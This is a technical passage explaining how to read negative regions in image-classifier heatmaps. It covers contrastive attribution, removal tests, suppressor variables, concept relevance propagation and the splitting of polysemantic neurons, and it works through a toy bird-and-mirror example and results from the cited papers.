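Researchers began comparing classes because positive-only LRP rules give nearly identical maps for different classes. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) introduced contrastive LRP, which subtracts the map of an artificial class that represents the opposite of the class being explained. Class activation maps, such as Grad-CAM, have a similar weakness. *CAPE CAM as a Probabilistic Ensemble for Enhanced DNN Interpretation* (Chowdhury, 2024) shows that they highlight much the same regions for a Siberian husky and an Alaskan malamute.

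In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) keep a pixel's score for a class only if it is positive and higher than the pixel's scores for all other classes, or negative and lower than all of them. In the bird photo, the mirror scores −1 for "bird" and −1.5 for "cat", so it goes blank on the bird map and stays blue on the cat map.

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, return to this idea. They argue that the habit of explaining logits is a main cause of heatmaps that highlight relevant and irrelevant things alike. Their procedure can sit on top of an existing attribution method. It first draws a map *H*ₖ for each class in a chosen set. Then it applies a softmax across the classes at every pixel,

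*M*ₖ = exp(*H*ₖ/*t*) / Σⱼ exp(*H*ⱼ/*t*)

where *t* = 0.1 exaggerates the differences. Last, it multiplies *H*ₖ by *M*ₖ wherever *M*ₖ beats an even split among the classes by more than 0.01, and sets the score to 0 everywhere else.

For the mirror, *M* is 0.993 for "bird" and 0.007 for "cat". The even split is 0.5, so the mirror stays blue on the bird map, at −0.99, and goes blank on the cat map. Gupta and Arora's rule gives the reverse, because the softmax is larger for the class whose logit the mirror lowers least. The result still depends on the arbitrary amount in the logits. In the network with the extra 1.5*q*, *M* is the same, but it multiplies +0.5 instead of −1, so the mirror turns red.

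The user has to choose which classes to compare. In *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, the first version of their work, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) suggest three options: classes that matter for the task, such as subtypes of a disease; the most probable classes plus the least probable one; or only the most and the least probable. They tested five attribution methods on six networks. One test used 12,500 mosaics, each made of four ImageNet pictures, and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the correct picture. With their framework, the share on ResNet-50 rose from 0.35 to 0.89 for guided backpropagation, from 0.72 to 0.91 for Grad-CAM and from 0.42 to 0.58 for Integrated Gradients. Gains on a vision transformer were smaller on average, though the share for guided backpropagation doubled from 0.27 to 0.54. In the February 2026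 revision, which covers 18 methods and 7 architectures, Walter and colleagues report an improvement of up to two times.

Walter and colleagues' other early tests were less striking. In COCO's everyday scenes, the share of attribution on the right object rose by only 0.04 on average. They also started from a blurred image and restored the highest-scoring pixels first, to see how soon the network recovered its prediction. The comparison improved the results by 0.01 or 0.02 on ResNet-50, but on the transformer they stayed level or got worse. Walter and colleagues point out that this test gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole object, whereas theirs may mark only the handle of a coffee mug, because the handle distinguishes it from a beer glass. They had better results when they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output. The compared maps changed more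 than the ordinary ones, as they should if they reflect what the network has learned.

The mosaic test suits this procedure well because the classes compared were the four in the mosaic. If we add a third class to the example, with the logit *car* = 3*q*, and weaken the correction in the bird logit from −3 to −1, the mirror scores +1 for "bird" and appears red. It scores +3 for "car", so a comparison with "car" removes it from the bird map. A comparison with "cat" alone, where it scores −1.5, leaves it red. "Car" is always among the compared classes when the mosaic contains a car, but in an ordinary photo somebody has to think of it, or the network has to rank it among the likely answers.

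### Subtracting the rivals

Subtraction removes the arbitrary amount altogether. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, begin with HiResCAM maps *A*ₖ. If the last layer is linear and has no biases, each map adds up to its class's logit. They prove that adding any picture at all to every class's map leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a heatmap may contain a whole pattern of red and blue with no bearing on the prediction. Their ContrastiveCAMs are the differences

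*C*(*k*, *j*) = *A*ₖ − *A*ⱼ

from which any such picture cancels. The differences also determine the probability. If *S*(*k*, *j*) is the sum of the scores in *C*(*k*, *j*), then

*P*ₖ = 1 / Σⱼ exp(−*S*(*k*, *j*))

In the bird photo, *S* is 4 for "bird" against "cat" and 0 for "bird" against itself, so the probability of "bird" is 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁴), or 98.2 percent, as before. The bird map alone gives only the bird logit, which is compatible with any probability.

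An ImageNet class has 999 rivals and therefore 999 of these maps. To get a single one, Setpal and Liu subtract the average over all classes:

*A*ₖ − (1/*K*) Σⱼ *A*ⱼ

where *K* is the number of classes. With only "bird" and "cat", the mirror's average score is −1.25, which leaves it at −1 + 1.25 = +0.25 for "bird". With "car" on the list too, and the correction back at −3, the average of −1, −1.5 and +3 is 0.17 and the mirror scores −1.17. One more class has turned it from red to blue. Taken singly, the rivals disagree as well: the mirror scores +0.5 for "bird" against "cat" and −4 for "bird" against "car". To call it evidence against a bird is to leave the sentence half finished, since the answer depends on what else the thing might be.

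An average also weights every class equally. On ImageNet, a map for "goldfinch" would subtract as much of the map for "cauliflower" as of the map for another small bird, even when the network assigns almost no probability to "cauliflower". Pairwise maps avoid this problem, but someone must choose which two classes to compare.

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) also subtracts the class average, and then sets negative results to zero. The paper tests both steps on 752 ImageNet images with outlined objects, measuring how much of the positive attribution lay on the object. On VGG16 the share was 0.49 without the subtraction, 0.40 with it, and 0.56 when negative results were also set to zero. On ResNet-50 the figures were 0.51, 0.44 and 0.58. The highest-scoring pixel was on the object more often after the subtraction, whether or not negative results were set to zero.

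Negative values can worsen results even on a measure that counts only positive attribution, probably because of how Kim and colleagues build the heatmap. They compute a score for each position in a late layer and multiply it by a map of the pixels behind that position. These maps overlap and can contain negative values, so a negative score at one position can cancel positive attribution on the object or create it elsewhere.

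The finding is a good reason to drop negative values when the aim is to locate an object, but it is weaker evidence that those values are wrong. In a photo of a cat and a dog, the signed map for "cat" can show the dog as counter-evidence. This helps readers see what nearly changed the answer, but it does not raise the localisation score. Kim and colleagues also blanked out random sets of pixels and checked whether the scores of those pixels predicted the fall in the logit. The correlation was weak for all three versions, between 0.068 and 0.071 on VGG16 and between 0.075 and 0.082 on ResNet-50.

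The table shows what each kind of comparison does to the mirror in the bird photo, with "bird" and "cat" as the only classes.

| Comparison | Mirror for "bird" | Mirror for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| None (single logit) | −1 | −1.5 |
| Pixel keeps only a winning score | 0 | −1.5 |
| Softmax across classes | −0.99 | 0 |
| Difference between the two classes | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Class average subtracted | +0.25 | −0.25 |
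| Class average subtracted, positive part only | +0.25 | 0 |

### What a contrast cancels

Contrast deals well with a neuron that has the same weight in both classes. Split "bird" into two classes, and let *y* detect yellow plumage and *r* a red breast:

*goldfinch* = 2*p* − 3*q* + 2*y*

*robin* = 2*p* − 3*q* + 2*r*

The difference is 2*y* − 2*r*. Neurons *p* and *q* drop out, and the mirror, which scored −1 for each bird, goes blank. This is correct if the question is why the network chose a goldfinch over a robin, because a mirror doesn't help to decide between them. The beak also goes blank, although it is the main reason for considering either bird. Walter and colleagues' procedure can keep the beak if the comparison also includes classes such as "cat" and "car", because both birds then score well above an even split at the beak.

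If a neuron favours one of the two classes, subtracting one logit from the other can't separate the features that activate it. In the original network, *p* raises "bird" over "cat" by 3.5 per unit of activation, whether a beak or a mirror activated it. The subtraction can still appear to separate them. On the cat logit alone, the mirror beside the cat and the parrot's beak in the other cat photo both score −1.5 through *p*. For *cat* − *bird*, the mirror scores −0.5 and the beak −3.5, so the beak, a good reason against "cat", stands out from the mirror, a spurious one. This difference comes entirely from *q*, which corrects for mirrors in the bird logit and enters the cat's explanation through the subtraction. If "bird" is replaced with a class "dog" that uses neither *p* nor *q*, both regions score −1.5 again. If the bird logit were just 2*p*, with no correction, both would score −3.5. The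 subtraction can therefore only add corrections that the network has already learned for the other class.

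## When a negative region can be read as a reason

Readers of a heatmap usually want to know whether a blue patch is a good reason for a lower class score. That depends on whether removing the patch would raise the score, whether a person can recognise what the patch shows, and whether its content is relevant to the class.

The mirror beside the cat meets the first two conditions and fails the last. Removing it raises the cat logit from 1.5 to 3, and anyone can see that it is a mirror. But in this example, mirrors appear in 1 percent of photos with a cat and 1 percent of photos without one, so a mirror is not evidence for or against a cat. The parrot's beak in the other cat photo meets all three conditions. A reader who checks only the first two for the mirror will wrongly conclude that the network has learned a relationship between cats and cars, when it has learned only the one between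 cats and beaks.

We can put a number on how much a pattern bears on a class. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a cat with the pattern = odds without knowing about it × P(pattern | cat) / P(pattern | no cat)

If we again treat the cat logit as the answer to a yes-or-no question, it is the logarithm of these odds. A pattern that is independent of the rest of the photo, given whether there is a cat, should move the logit by the logarithm of the ratio on the right. For the mirror that ratio is 1, so the logit should not change. The network subtracts 1.5, which would be correct if mirrors were about 4.5 times as common in photos without cats as in photos with them. A change of −1.5 is about right for a beak that appears in 1 percent of photos without a cat and 0.22 percent of photos with one.

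In practice, a negative region can usually be read as a reason only in part. Each ImageNet photo has a single label, and a photo with a prominent car mirror is probably labeled as some kind of car. The mirror is therefore some evidence against the label "tabby cat", even if cats sit beside cars as often as anywhere else. But a trained network might subtract 1.5 from the "tabby cat" score when the data justify subtracting only 0.5, and the heatmap would show only the total.

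### Taking the region out

Removal tests check whether a region really lowers the score. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, built their heatmaps directly from such a test. They divided the image into small squares, usually 8 by 8 pixels, and gave square *i* the score

log [ *P*(class | whole image) / *P*(class | image without *i*) ]

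The score is negative if the class becomes more probable without the square.

The difficulty is choosing what to put in the gap. In one example from Yi and colleagues, VGG19 gave a photo of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, a probability of 0.44 for the right class. Filling part of the bird with random values from a bell curve lowered this to 0.19. Filling part of the background the same way lowered it further, to 0.16, because the network had not been trained on images like that. Yi and colleagues therefore trained a second network to generate plausible contents for a square from its surroundings, and averaged the classifier's predictions over several of these fillings. With this method, changes to the background made little difference.

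They then removed the negative regions of ImageNet test images bit by bit, and the average probability of the predicted class rose. Damage to an image usually makes a classifier less confident, so the rise is unlikely to be a side effect of the damage. The result is good evidence that the regions lower the class's score, but it is not fully independent evidence, since each square's score was already defined by what happens when that square is removed. The test also shows that the effects persist when many squares are removed together.

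If removing negative regions raises the probability of a class, that doesn't show that the regions bear on the class. Removing the mirror beside the cat raises the probability of "cat" from 82 to 95 percent, even though the mirror has no bearing on whether the animal is a cat.

Yi and colleagues also give examples that make sense to a human reader. In a photo of a bell cote, a small structure that houses church bells, the bell supports the class, while a clock opposes it and supports the class "analog clock". In another photo, VGG19 mistook an ox for a hartebeest, an African antelope. The heatmap for "ox" shows the face supporting the class and the horns opposing it. Oxen can have horns, but all the hartebeests in the training photos have them and some of the oxen don't, so horns make hartebeest more likely relative to ox.

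The ox example is convincing because it rests on a fact about the training data, but a third example lacks this support. VGG19 classified a parachute as a balloon, and the heatmap marks the rope as evidence against "balloon". Yi and colleagues explain this by saying that balloons have no rope, but many hot-air balloons do. The explanation may still be right for the training photos. However, a neuron that responds to both ropes and something else could have produced the same mark, and the rope would be just as easy to recognise.

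### When the minus sign depends on the method

Most heatmaps aren't made by removal, and a negative score from another method may mean something different. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, examined this on tasks simple enough to have a known answer. They built 21 datasets from the logical operations AND, OR and exclusive-or, and added inputs that didn't affect the output. They trained small convolutional networks and transformers on these datasets and applied 14 attribution methods.

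A method failed on an example if any input needed for the answer scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input. Among networks that had learned the task perfectly, Integrated Gradients failed least often, on about 25 percent of examples. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, failed most often, on about 53 percent. All the methods had trouble with exclusive-or.

Schwenke and Atzmueller also tried three ways to treat negative scores: leaving them alone, setting them to zero, and dropping the minus sign. They judged each treatment by how well it ranked the inputs the network needed, and the best treatment depended on the heatmap method. Dropping the sign worked best for Integrated Gradients, which suggests that a large negative score often marked a needed input, as a large positive one did. Setting negative scores to zero worked best for DeepLIFT and one version of LRP, and leaving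 them alone worked best for Grad-CAM. A rule for reading blue patches in one method's heatmaps may therefore not carry over to another's. Because the test measured only ranking, it doesn't show how often a negative score is false.

Exclusive-or also shows that the sign of an input's score can be correct for one example but misleading as a general rule. Switching on one input, *b*, raises the output from 0 to 1 if the other input, *a*, is off, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if *a* is on. When both are on, *b* does lower the output, but the general claim that *b* lowers it is false half the time. Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that one number per input can't express such relations, and recommend scores for pairs of inputs. They also suspect that exclusive-or is rare in images, since seeing a dog doesn't rule out a cat. That is true of the contents of a photo, but less so of classifiers that must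 choose a single label.

### Putting the concept in

The best case for reading negative scores comes from Hesse and colleagues, who tested what happens when a concept appears. They define a neuron as encoding a concept's absence if the concept's presence lowers the neuron's activation. This definition applies to one image at a time, so it allows for cases like exclusive-or. It concerns only the effect on the neuron. Formally, a concept can be any family of patterns with a shared effect, whether or not a person would group them together.

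An ordinary heatmap misses most encoded absences because it can only mark what is in the photo. If a network recognises Border Collies partly by the absence of Leonberger features, a photo of a Border Collie will rarely contain anything to mark as negative evidence. Hesse and colleagues therefore draw the heatmap for a class on images of other classes. On a photo of a Leonberger, the heatmap for "Border Collie" can show the snout as negative evidence.

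They warn that a negative score found this way doesn't guarantee an encoded absence, since attribution methods are noisy. For each channel in a late layer of ResNet-50, they compared the photos containing its ten most inhibiting patches with ten random photos. The average negative attribution was 178 for the selected photos, but even the random ones averaged 112, nearly two-thirds as much. Some of that 112 may be real inhibition rather than noise, because random photos can contain inhibiting features too.

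The patch test mentioned earlier is more direct. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, the researchers found the 100 ImageNet validation images that activated it most. Into a random corner of each image, they then pasted either a random 48-by-48-pixel patch or one of the eight patches that had activated the channel least. The table shows the average activations before the ReLU or similar function, and how many channels responded significantly differently to the two kinds of patch. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

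| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Channels or neurons with significant inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 512 of 512 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 2,036 of 2,048 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | 615 of 768 |

The random patches rule out the explanation that any foreign square in the corner would do the same. The size of the square also matters. With squares of 64 by 64 pixels, the average in VGG19 fell to −0.38, compared with 2.41 for random patches of that size.

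Hesse and colleagues chose the patches because they activated the channel so little, so some drop was likely. But the test also shows that the inhibition carries over to photos that strongly excite the channel, where it can change the output. The channel counts show that nearly every channel can be inhibited by something, but not how much of the inhibition helps to recognise a class. The test would count a mirror pasted into a photo of a cat as a success, just as it would a beak, because the mirror lowers the cat logit from 3 to 1.5.

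Hesse and colleagues also tested whether the inhibition affects predictions. For every validation image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches along the image's border. The prediction changed in 84 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for random patches. Much of this effect came from the patches adding evidence for other classes, since a picture of a Leonberger also activates the neurons that detect Leonbergers. When the patches could only lower activations, the prediction changed in 8.2 percent of cases, compared with 3.5 percent for random patches. Inhibition alone therefore changes some predictions, but far fewer than the unrestricted patches do.

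### A shortcut that showed up in blue

The most practical argument for looking at negative scores comes from photographs of skin lesions. In the ISIC collection, photos of benign lesions often include brightly coloured markers, and a network can learn to classify images by the marker instead of the lesion. Hesse and colleagues reproduced an extreme form of this problem by adding an artificial marker to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones.

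An established remedy adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the heatmap for the correct class puts weight on the marker. Only benign images had markers, so this penalised the network for using a marker as evidence for "benign". But the network could still treat a missing marker as evidence for "malignant". The "malignant" heatmap for a benign image revealed this, because the marker was strongly negative. Hesse and colleagues then applied the penalty to the heatmaps for both classes. The table gives the average accuracy over five training runs.

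| Training | Markers on benign images only | No markers | Markers on malignant images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty on the correct class | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty on both classes | 89% | 81% | 59% |

On images without markers, the network trained with both penalties reached 81 percent, the same as a network trained without any markers. Using both penalties instead of one made little difference there, but it made a much larger difference on the reversed test, where the markers were on the malignant images. When the bias affected only half of the training images, the network with both penalties reached 64 percent on the reversed test, compared with 46 percent for the network with one.

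Some bias remained. With both penalties, the network recognised only 43 percent of malignant lesions that had a marker, up from 17 percent with one penalty. Hesse and colleagues also knew where the markers were, because they had added them, and they chose the strength of the penalty by its results on unbiased data. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut would have neither advantage.

Whether the marker is relevant to the class depends on the data. It identifies benign lesions perfectly in the training images, so the network was right to learn it, but it is unrelated to cancer in a clinic. The negative score therefore accurately reflected what the network had learned, but it was a bad reason to rule out a malignant lesion. The mirror beside the cat is different because it was unrelated to cats even in the training data. A heatmap shows both the marker and the mirror as negative regions that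 anyone can recognise.

### Patterns that people can recognise

Polysemantic neurons make these patches harder to interpret. If they only lengthen a channel's list of absences, the claim that networks encode absences still holds. But this argument gives less support to a second claim, that channels often encode the absence of classes closely related to the one they help to recognise. The evidence for that claim is pictures, and the selection determines which ones readers see. Hesse and colleagues published three hand-picked patches for each channel, and all eight candidates for two of the channels. They say that these larger sets show the absence of multiple concepts, in line with earlier work on polysemantic neurons.

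Suppose the eight patches that lower the cat logit most are five beaks and three mirrors. Someone who picks three beaks will report that the network uses the absence of birds to recognise cats. The three mirrors are just as consistent, but nobody would present them as sensible reasoning. Picking patches with one meaning makes the result easier to recognise and more likely to look relevant.

Hesse and colleagues reply that the pattern is unlikely to arise by chance, since ImageNet has so many pairs of classes. They also had ResNet-50 classify the inhibiting patches on their own, and in each of the three examples it assigned at least one patch to a related class, such as "German shepherd" or "squirrel monkey". This confirms that the patches contain something the network recognises, but it is weak evidence of a pattern. ImageNet has so many dog classes that eight random photos have a better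 than even chance of including at least one dog. A stronger test would be to choose the channels in advance and count how many of the eight patches come from related classes.

Hamblin and colleagues tested whether people can make sense of a feature's excitation and inhibition together. Their 48 participants saw six image crops that strongly excited a feature of InceptionV1. They then had to pick, from nine more crops, the one that would excite the feature most and the one that would inhibit it most. The other seven affected the feature only moderately but strongly activated its layer as a whole. Participants learned the right answers after each trial. The test covered 15 features from each of three layers, one early, one middle and one late.

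People identified the exciting image well in all three layers, but they were significantly better at finding the inhibiting image in the first layer than in the later ones (*p* ≈ 0.00001). Guessing the inhibiting image would be right about one time in eight, since it had to differ from the image already chosen. In the first layer, the opposite of an exciting image is often easy to imagine. For example, a feature excited by orange above black is inhibited by black above orange. In later layers, the most inhibiting image often seemed unrelated to the exciting ones.

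Polysemantic neurons alone can't explain the difficulty, because the features Hamblin and colleagues used were directions found by grouping similar activations, not single neurons. Earlier work had found such directions particularly easy for people to interpret. If a late feature were usually inhibited by something closely related to what excites it, people should have done better, since another breed would be a natural guess after six pictures of one breed of dog. The experiment therefore counts against treating the Border Collie example as typical, though not decisively. It used a different network and only the single most inhibiting image, while Hesse and colleagues looked at channels that mattered a great deal for a particular class.

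The experiment also required people to predict inhibiting images, not just recognize what they show. People may easily recognize a mirror, for example, but fail to predict that it inhibits "cat". An unexpected pattern can also be relevant. Few people would guess that horns count against an ox, but the training photos support it. Intuition can suggest which blue regions to investigate, but finding out whether they bear on the class requires checking the data.

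### Regions that only cancel noise

A region can lower the score and help the network get the right answer without being related to the class. Statisticians call an input like this a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from a case with two inputs:

*x*₁ = *z* + *η*

*x*₂ = *η*

Here *z* is the class, coded as 1 or −1, and *η* is noise unrelated to the class. The best classifier computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, which equals *z*. It gives the second input a weight of −1, although that input alone can't predict the class better than chance.

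A network might recognise a bird by its bright breast. The brightness of the breast in a photo depends on the plumage and the daylight, while the brightness of the sky depends only on the daylight, so the network can correct for the light by subtracting the sky. If plumage and daylight each contribute 1 to brightness, the breast scores +2 and the sky −1, for a total of 1. Blacking out the sky raises the score to 2, so the sky passes the removal test. The sky is also easy to recognise, but a bright sky is not evidence against this bird.

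Neuron *q* does something similar in the bird logit. If mirrors are unrelated to birds, *q* is a suppressor, but the noise it removes comes from the network's own shared neuron instead of the daylight. An exact correction leaves the mirror blank in the heatmap because the two contributions fall on the same region and cancel. The sky, however, stays blue even when the correction is perfect, because the breast and the sky are in different places.

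The suppressor's weight can be large. For noise that is only partly shared between the two inputs, Wilming and colleagues derive the best weights as

*w*₁ = *α* and *w*₂ = −*α* *c* *s*₁/*s*₂

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two inputs, *c* is the correlation between them, and *α* scales the weights to a total length of 1. In one of their examples *c* is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5. The weights are then 0.70 for the informative input and −0.71 for the suppressor. A suppressor need not be negative, either. *w*₂ turns positive when *c* is negative, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) likewise finds that a suppressor's influence can have either sign and can be stronger or weaker than the signal's. Some red regions in heatmaps may therefore be suppressors too.

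Wilming and colleagues worked out that several common explanation methods give the suppressor a nonzero score. These are gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values) and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. A removal test also rates the suppressor as important, because setting its weight to zero in the example above raises the average squared error by 0.25. That rating is correct if the aim is to know what the network uses.

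They propose that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the class. One could object that this is too strict, because the sky does carry information once we know how bright the breast looks, and a network that ignored it would make more mistakes. But people who see a blue sky region marked as evidence against a bird are unlikely to realize that the network is using it to correct for the lighting. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that an explanation may suggest changing something that has no effect on the real-world outcome. Here, a darker sky would raise the network's score without changing the bird's species.

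One remedy replaces each input's weight with its covariance with the network's output:

*a*ⱼ = Cov(*x*ⱼ, *f*(*x*))

In the simple case, the output is *z* and the suppressor *x*₂ is independent of *z*, so the suppressor gets a score of 0 and the breast keeps a positive score. The method can do this because it uses the data as well as the network. Wilming and colleagues found that every method that gave the suppressor exactly zero took the statistics of the training data into account.

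The covariance doesn't clear the mirror beside the cat, however. If mirrors, cats and beaks appear independently, then

Cov(mirror, *cat*) = Cov(mirror, 3*c* − 1.5*p*) = −1.5 × Var(mirror)

which is negative. The sky drops out because the finished output no longer depends on the daylight. The mirror stays because the cat logit really is lower in photos with mirrors. The remedy removes inputs that the network uses to cancel noise, but not inputs that the network treats wrongly.

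Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the covariance idea to networks whose weights effectively change from image to image. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model to the network around one image. It then computes how each input varies with that model's output, giving more weight to training images similar to the one in question. They illustrate the need for it with three inputs:

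*x*₁ = *s*₁ + *d*, *x*₂ = *s*₂ − *d*, *x*₃ = *d*

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are independent signals, the class is the sign of *s*₁*s*₂, and *d* is noise. A perfect classifier can use the sign of (*x*₁ − *x*₃)(*x*₂ + *x*₃). The slope of this product with respect to *x*₃ is *s*₁ − *s*₂, which is positive in some cases and negative in others, although *x*₃ is noise and carries no information about the class. The covariance cancels this slope if the neighbourhood is wide enough to preserve how the inputs vary together.

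In tests on artificial images with known answers, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods on the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate against a background of correlated noise, simple edge detectors that don't use the network did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues caution that the method needs training images that line up with one another, as brain scans do, and may fail on ordinary photographs. They compare the inputs with the model's output rather than the true labels, because using the labels would explain the task instead of the model. PatternLocal would therefore probably keep the mirror beside the cat, for the same reason the simpler covariance does.

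Finding out whether the mirror is relevant to "cat" requires comparing it with the labels. The table gives the results of each check for the mirror and the parrot's beak, using the original cat logit and the frequencies assumed above.

| Check | Mirror beside the cat | Parrot's beak |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the photo | Logit rises from 1.5 to 3 | Logit rises from 1.5 to 3 |
| Paste it into a photo of a cat alone | Logit falls from 3 to 1.5 | Logit falls from 3 to 1.5 |
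| Ask a person what it is | A mirror | A beak |
| Covariance with the network's output | Negative | Negative |
| Frequency in photos without and with a cat | 1% and 1% | 1% and 0.22% |

Only the frequencies distinguish car mirrors from beaks as evidence against a cat, and counting them is fairly easy once someone thinks to do it. Among 1,000 photos of cats, we would expect about ten with a car mirror and about two with a beak. If the network's penalty on mirrors were justified, only about two would have a mirror.

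## Separating a neuron's meanings before reading the heatmap

Counting photos can show that a mirror is no evidence against a cat, but it can't explain why the network treats the mirror as evidence against one. To explain that, we have to trace the −1.5 to the neuron that carries it, then work out which of that neuron's meanings was active in the photo.

### A heatmap for one neuron

Concept relevance propagation, or CRP, is a tool for the tracing. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, pass relevance back as in ordinary LRP, but at a chosen layer they let it through one channel and block the others:

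*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) × *m*ⱼ*R*ⱼ

Here *m*ⱼ is 1 for the chosen channel and 0 for the rest. The result is a heatmap of that channel's contribution to the class score, and the maps for all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP map. Adding up a channel's scores inside a region gives the region's contribution through that channel, so a user can start from a blue patch and rank the channels by these sums.

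For the bird on the car mirror, the map for *p* has +2 on the beak and +2 on the mirror, and the map for *q* has −3 on the mirror. For the mirror, the ordinary heatmap shows only the total, −1, so here CRP alone reveals that the network is correcting something. This works only with an LRP rule that keeps negative scores. Under LRP α1β0, no relevance reaches *q*, so its map is empty.

For the cat beside the car, CRP traces the whole −1.5 to *p*. To find out what *p* stands for, the user looks at reference images, usually those that activate the channel most. But a channel can fire strongly without affecting the class in question, so Achtibat and colleagues pick the images in which the channel has the highest relevance for a chosen class. For a penalty, the user would have to search for the lowest relevance instead, because *p* never adds anything to the cat logit. That search would return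 photos of beaks and photos of mirrors, all scoring −1.5, so the user still couldn't tell which of the two *p* responded to in this image.

The approach works well when a channel has a single meaning. In a VGG-16 network, Achtibat and colleagues found several filters (another word for channels) that all fire for buttons and keys. On a photo of a remote control, the filters for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control", and the filter for rectangular keyboard keys had negative relevance. This negative evidence is credible because keyboard keys are a good reason to prefer "laptop". On a photo of a laptop, the signs were almost reversed.

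Filter 361 of a similar network is harder to interpret. It responds to thin white strokes, and the network uses it to recognise watermarks on photos of safes, whistles and can openers, as well as the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs. If a class had a negative weight on this filter because of the watermarks, a puma's whiskers would also appear blue in that class's heatmap. Achtibat and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that each channel stands for exactly one concept, but acknowledge that sets of filters generally encode concepts together. They also warn that removing the filter could harm recognition of the classes for which it is legitimately useful.

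They tested CRP by asking people recruited online, 25 for each explanation method, to judge whether a black border around a photo had influenced a classifier. With CRP, participants were right 89 percent of the time when it had and 73 percent when it hadn't. The figures were 75 and 53 percent for Grad-CAM, and 54 and 50 percent for Integrated Gradients, whose results were close to guessing. Participants nevertheless rated the CRP explanations the least clear. A black border is a single, easily named concept, so we can't tell from this study how people cope with a channel like *p*.

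### Choosing neurons to split

A late layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, too many to inspect by eye. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* proposes a score for ranking them. The method takes the 50 image patches that activate a channel most and turns them into vectors with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It then sorts the vectors into between two and five clusters and computes three measures: how well separated the clusters are (*S*), how closely they follow the dataset's class labels (*Q*), and how much better the best text description fits each cluster than the second best (*D*). Each measure is compared with its values on randomised data and rescaled so that 0.5 means chance. The index is the product

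PSI = *Ŝ* × *Q̂* × *D̂*

so a channel needs good marks on all three to rank high.

In ResNet-50, the index distinguished real channels from randomised ones with a score of 0.987 in layer4 and 0.940 in layer3, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's text at one point gives 0.599 for layer4, which contradicts its table and introduction. A more serious problem with *S* is that the randomisation rotates all the vectors together, which leaves the distances between them unchanged and should therefore leave *S* unchanged too. The paper reports that *S* alone separates real from randomised channels perfectly, but it is hard to see how it could.

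The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches per channel instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated with the original at only 0.42, and agreement between two text encoders on *D* was only 0.21. A high index is a reason to examine a channel, but it doesn't settle how polysemantic the channel is. *DPMI*, another index, had a rank correlation of 0.755 with the correct answers on a toy benchmark but only 0.255 on a small trained transformer whose workings could be checked independently. By this measure, language models were significantly more polysemantic than vision models.

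The paper on the first index uses a patch-swap test to check that the clusters are relevant to the neuron's activation, not just to CLIP. For ten high-scoring channels in layer4, the test replaced the patch that activated the channel most in an image. Using another patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range. Using a patch from the neuron's other cluster or from an unrelated neuron lowered it. Pasting a patch from the same cluster elsewhere in the image made almost no difference.

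The drop for the other cluster is odd, because both meanings excite *p*, so replacing a mirror with a beak would leave it at 1. Perhaps a real neuron also depends on the surroundings, so that a beak on a car door excites it less than a beak on a bird. The test measured only the neuron's activation. A version for negative evidence would also record a class score and check whether patches from both clusters lower that score.

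### Sorting a neuron's meanings by their causes

A beak and a mirror produce the same activation in *p*, but they probably reach it through different neurons in the layer below. Most splitting methods rely on this. Suppose the layer below *p* contains a neuron *t* that fires for pointed tips, a neuron *g* for glass and a neuron *s* for smooth surfaces, and let

*p* = 0.8*t* + 0.8*g* + 0.2*s*

A beak sets *t* and *s* to 1, and a mirror sets *g* and *s* to 1, so *p* is 1 either way. The contributions of *t*, *g* and *s* are (0.8, 0, 0.2) for the beak and (0, 0.8, 0.2) for the mirror, so a reader can tell the two apart by looking one layer down.

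*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a procedure. It takes the 100 images that activate a neuron most and computes, for each image, the contribution of every neuron in the layer below, as activation times slope. It groups these lists of contributions with k-means, a clustering method in which the user sets the number of clusters. Each cluster becomes a "virtual" neuron. The procedure assigns a new photo to the virtual neuron whose cluster centre is nearest to the photo's own list of contributions. The photo of the cat beside the car gives (0, 0.8, 0.2), which is the mirror's centre, so the −1.5 belongs to the mirror part of *p*. The photo with the parrot gives (0.8, 0, 0.2), so its −1.5 belongs to the beak part.

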